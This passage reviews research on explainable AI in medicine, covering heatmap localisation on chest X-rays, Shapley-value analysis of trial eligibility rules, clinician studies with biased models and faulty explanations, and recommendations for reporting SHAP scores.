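A developer who already suspects a particular shortcut can test for it without a heatmap. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses models that each detect one kind of difference between images, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a model can tell the positive X-rays in a dataset from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals curated. The test covers only shortcuts for which someone has built a detector, so heatmaps remain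 useful for suggesting new shortcuts.

Attributions can raise similar suspicions about models that use patient records. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model that predicts death in intensive care, in which a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. The association is real, but the model could predict poorly in a hospital with different visiting customs. For a more systematic search, *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* (2025) suggests listing the top-scoring features separately for correct predictions, false alarms and missed cases, then comparing their frequencies and typical values. It warns that the same features may top all three lists.

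### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' markings

A more common way to evaluate medical heatmaps is to check whether they highlight the diseased area. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven methods on ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group of radiologists did the same to measure how well radiologists agree.

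The researchers measured overlap, which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, and hit rate, which is how often the highest-scored point falls inside the correct outline. GradCAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap was on average 26.6% lower than the second group of radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*, a news report on the study, gives 24% for the overlap.

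Results varied greatly between findings. For small lung lesions, GradCAM's overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists'. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was 56.1% higher. GradCAM did worst on small or irregular shapes, probably because it produced a grid of only 14 by 14 squares, which was then stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels wide. The radiologists' best average overlap with the reference outlines was only 0.72, so the outlines are partly a matter of judgment.

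Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* presents the study as a test of how reliably heatmaps identify disease, which is different from testing whether they describe the model. Suppose a network detects collapsed lungs by looking for the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. A faithful heatmap would highlight the drain and score poorly for missing the lung. A heatmap that always highlighted the middle of the chest would locate enlarged hearts well, even if it did not depend on the model at all.

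Saporta and colleagues likewise note that a misplaced heatmap in their results could reflect a bad model, a bad heatmap method, or both. The networks recognised support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but GradCAM's highest-scored point fell on the device only 36% of the time. The networks might have used some other part of the image, or GradCAM might have shown incorrectly which part they used. Only a further test, such as removing the device from the image, could distinguish these explanations.

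A low localisation score is still a good reason not to use a heatmap to find a lesion, whatever the cause. Saporta and colleagues also found that GradCAM's overlap was somewhat higher when the model was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285. They suggest heatmaps may be safer to use with confident positive predictions. But the correlation is too weak for confidence to be a reliable guide for any one image, and a model that has learned a shortcut can also be confident.

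### Choosing who can enter a clinical trial

Researchers also use Shapley values to design clinical trials. Liu and colleagues studied the rules that determine which patients with advanced lung cancer may join a trial, in *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI* (2021). They used the records of 61,094 patients to imitate completed trials under different combinations of rules. The features are the eligibility rules, and the value of each combination is the hazard ratio, which is the death rate in the treated group divided by that in the comparison group. A rule's Shapley value is the average change in the hazard ratio when it is added to a combination of the other rules.

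Many common eligibility rules, including several based on laboratory results, had little effect on the hazard ratio. On average, relaxing restrictive rules more than doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the hazard ratio by 0.05. Patients the original trials would have excluded might therefore benefit from the treatments.

A rule in a trial may have an effect even if its Shapley value is near zero, because opposite contributions can cancel, as in Huang and Marques-Silva's counterexamples.

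| Rules applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| A only | 0.84 |
| B only | 0.78 |
| A and B | 0.74 |

Rule A raises the hazard ratio by 0.04 if it is added before rule B and lowers it by 0.04 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is 0. Rule B's Shapley value is −0.06. If a designer dropped rule A as irrelevant, the hazard ratio would rise from 0.74 to 0.78, and the treatment would look less effective.

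This objection applies to any decision based on the Shapley value alone. It weakens Liu and colleagues' main result less, because they recalculated the hazard ratio after relaxing the rules, which would reveal a combined effect hidden by the averages. The recalculation still depends on hospital records, in which treated and untreated patients may differ in unrecorded ways. Some rules exist to protect patients from side effects, so Liu and colleagues looked at safety data from other trials as well as survival.

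### Clinicians shown a biased model

Clinicians who see an explanation for one patient usually cannot run such checks. The explanation helps them only if it leads them to accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 US states.

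Participants read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, examination and laboratory results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Each participant first assessed two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

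The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density, so an attentive reader could in principle have noticed that the model was not relying on the lungs.

Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table shows the changes from that baseline in percentage points.

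| What participants saw | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The prediction and the heatmap together produced the gain of 4.4 points. The heatmaps account for only about 1.5 points of it, and the two intervals overlap so much that this difference could easily be due to chance.

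With the biased model, participants who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A useful benefit is therefore possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not offset the 11.3-point loss. Participants read written cases instead of examining patients, so the loss might be larger or smaller on a real ward.

The heatmaps failed here even though they contained a warning. A more faithful method might not have helped, because participants would still have had to work out what a highlighted bone meant and then overrule the model.

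Studies that test only correct advice cannot detect whether explanations lead clinicians to follow wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only cases in which the diagnostic advice was right, and lists this as a limitation. In such a study, an explanation that made clinicians follow every recommendation would look like a success.

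### Separating the explanation from the prediction

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna et al., 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated AI explanations of medical images. Attribution methods appeared in 37 of them. About two thirds of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

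The review counts as positive 23 of the 34 studies that directly measured the effect on clinical decisions. This overstates the value of explanations, because some of those studies compared an AI system that included explanations with no AI. In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons assessed 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's predictions and 88.5% when SmoothGrad heatmaps were added. The review lists this as an improvement from 82.5% to 88.5%, but 5.2 of those 6 points came before the surgeons saw a heatmap. The remaining 0.8-point gain was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes surgeons made in response to heatmaps were wrong.

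In one study, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed. In another, 45 doctors in an emergency department used GradCAM heatmaps in their routine work when reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses. A separate trial at three medical centres reported a significant improvement, so heatmaps may work better in some settings.

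Clinicians' opinions of explanations were much more favourable. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. But only six studies directly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from wrong predictions, and only two of those found a benefit. Both changed how clinicians received the advice, for example by showing evidence for and against a diagnosis. In a study with the opposite result, ten clinicians followed the AI's predictions 86% of the time, although some were deliberately wrong.

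Ud Din and colleagues think that explanations based on examples, such as similar past cases and counterfactual images, are more promising than heatmaps. A counterfactual image shows how an X-ray would have to change to get a different prediction. The largest study in their review supports this view, as its 118 participants preferred counterfactual images to LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation. But they were not experts, so the result may not apply to clinicians.

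In a smaller experiment, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tested whether doctors turn to explanations when the advice seems wrong. They recorded where 19 intensive-care doctors looked while treating a mannequin with simulated sepsis. The doctors looked at the AI screen more often when it recommended an unsafe dose, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe doses. Almost all of the increase was in fixations on the recommendation. Each explanation received 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, but the study was too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

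Ud Din and colleagues cite this study as showing that doctors do not pay more attention to explanations when advice is unsafe, but the data do not support so strong a claim. The study provides firmer evidence that the doctors' questionnaire ratings of how useful each explanation was did not correlate with how much they had looked at it.

### Deliberately faulty explanations for insulin doses

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. The researchers explain its recommendations with an extension of the Shapley value that scores pairs of features as well as single ones. Eight clinicians, four of them junior, chose doses for 40 cases under three conditions, and the researchers compared each dose with an expert panel's.

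| What clinicians saw | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records only | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Records and recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Records, recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

As with the neurosurgeons, the additional gain in accuracy from the explanations was not statistically significant. Accuracy improved mainly among the junior clinicians, while confidence rose in both groups.

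In ten further tests, the researchers kept the recommended dose but made the explanation faulty by shuffling its scores among the features, without telling the clinicians. The system's benefit, measured by combining accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases became negative. Junior clinicians were the most affected. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few clinicians and cases, but the result suggests that clinicians respond to the content of an explanation and that a bad one can make good advice less useful.

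The faulty explanations were designed to be implausible, and experts had checked that they did not match even rare clinical situations. The experiment therefore did not test plausible but unfaithful explanations, which Jacovi and Goldberg consider more dangerous.

He and colleagues' explanations of an insulin-dosing model may match medical knowledge without matching the model's behaviour. After three experts reviewed early versions, the researchers added penalties for attribution scores that conflicted with medical knowledge. One patient's insulin had been halved the day before, and his blood sugar had risen. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. With the penalties, it showed the combination raising the dose. The share of the experts' chosen features that appeared in the explanation's top ten rose from 58.6% to 80.6%.

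But the insulin model had not changed. If it really did respond to rising blood sugar in the wrong way, the original explanation was a useful warning, and the penalties removed it. The penalties also compete with the aim of matching the model's outputs, so the new scores can't fit the sampled outputs better than the best unpenalized scores, and will usually fit them worse. To make a system safer, a developer should correct the model when it conflicts with medical knowledge, then explain the corrected model.

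### Whether hospitals should require explanations

Two articles from 2021 argue that regulators should put validation ahead of explanation. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, argues that current explanation methods are unlikely to improve decisions about individual patients. A heatmap shows which part of an image was important to a model's output, but not what mattered about that part. A doctor who sees a highlighted patch of lung may assume that the model responded to the same abnormality they noticed. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend testing models thoroughly on data from inside and outside the hospital, and they caution against requiring explanations for clinical use.

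Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that such explanations come from a second algorithm, which produces a rationale after the prediction and may not reflect how the model works. Users may then believe they understand the model when they don't. Babic and colleagues want regulators to focus on whether a system is safe and effective, which clinical trials can show. Their objection applies most strongly to methods such as LIME, which approximate the original model with a simpler one. Exact Shapley values are computed directly from the original model's outputs, but very different models can have the same values, so they can also give users a false sense of understanding.

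The experiments with clinicians have since supported both articles' doubts about using explanations at the bedside. The case for explanations is stronger during development and review, because validation can also miss problems. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023) discusses a model that predicts which patients with pneumonia will die. The model learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, which was true in the training data because doctors had sent them to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them.

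Ordinary validation would not reveal this flaw. Patients with asthma in the test data would have received the same intensive care, so the model's predictions for them would be accurate, as they would be at any other hospital with a similar policy. The danger arises only if a hospital uses the predictions to send such patients home. A trial might detect the harm, but only after exposing patients to it. A reviewer who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have a reason to investigate, but would need to know how the hospital treats asthma to explain it.

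DeGrave and colleagues go further and call explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical use. Their study supports a narrower rule, that developers should search for shortcuts, test the ones they suspect and publish the results. A heatmap can easily satisfy a rule that only requires an explanation for each prediction, and the evidence gives little reason to expect heatmaps to protect patients. Ud Din and colleagues similarly conclude that no empirical evidence supports the assumption that any explanation makes a system safer.

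Hospitals can judge a tool without asking for an explanation of each prediction. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (August 2026) gives clinicians seven questions, including what decision the tool would change, whether its developers studied similar patients, how they defined the outcome and what happens when the model is wrong. The outcome question would help with the pneumonia model, because whether a patient died despite intensive care is a different outcome from whether the patient would have died at home.

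### What to report alongside SHAP scores

Many medical papers train a model on patient records, rank the features by SHAP and describe the top ones as key predictors. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) use one such paper as their example in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*. Its model predicts *E. coli* infection among 52,554 intensive-care patients, 7.9% of whom were infected. The highest-ranked features were sex, age, sepsis, sedative use and potassium levels. The model's AUC was 0.745, which Zhang and colleagues call modest for clinical use, and all the data came from one database.

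Zhang and colleagues recommend rejecting a model if its most important features have no plausible biological connection to the outcome. This rule is too strict, because a sound model may rely on a suppressor variable. It can also be too lenient, because a plausible feature may contain information that doctors would not have at the time of the prediction. An unexpected feature is a reason to investigate a model before deciding whether to reject it.

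The following list combines their other recommendations with what the studies above suggest. A paper that reports SHAP scores should also report:

1. How well the model predicts, including on patients from other hospitals. Besides AUC, this means calibration, or whether about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% turn out to have the disease. Zhang and colleagues also suggest a comparison with a simpler model that people can read directly. If the two perform equally well, the simpler one may make SHAP unnecessary.
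2. The version of SHAP, the background population and the output that the scores explain. In the *E. coli* study, the researchers discarded many uninfected patients to balance the training data. Unless a developer corrects for this, the model's average prediction may be far above the true rate of 7.9%, and the scores will compare each patient with a risk that no real ward has.
3. When and why staff recorded each feature. Sedative use, for example, might be a consequence of the illness if it began after the first symptoms.
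4. How much the scores vary. Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis on 1,000 resampled datasets or with several random seeds. Developers should also recalculate the scores after any change to the model, since Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, found that making clinical models fairer can reorder their features.
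5. The evidence for each conclusion drawn from the scores. "The model relies on potassium" needs a test that changes the potassium values and reruns the model. "Potassium affects the risk of infection" needs separate causal evidence.
6. If clinicians will see the scores, how accurately they decide with the prediction alone and with the scores added. The test should include cases in which the model is wrong, and report those results separately.
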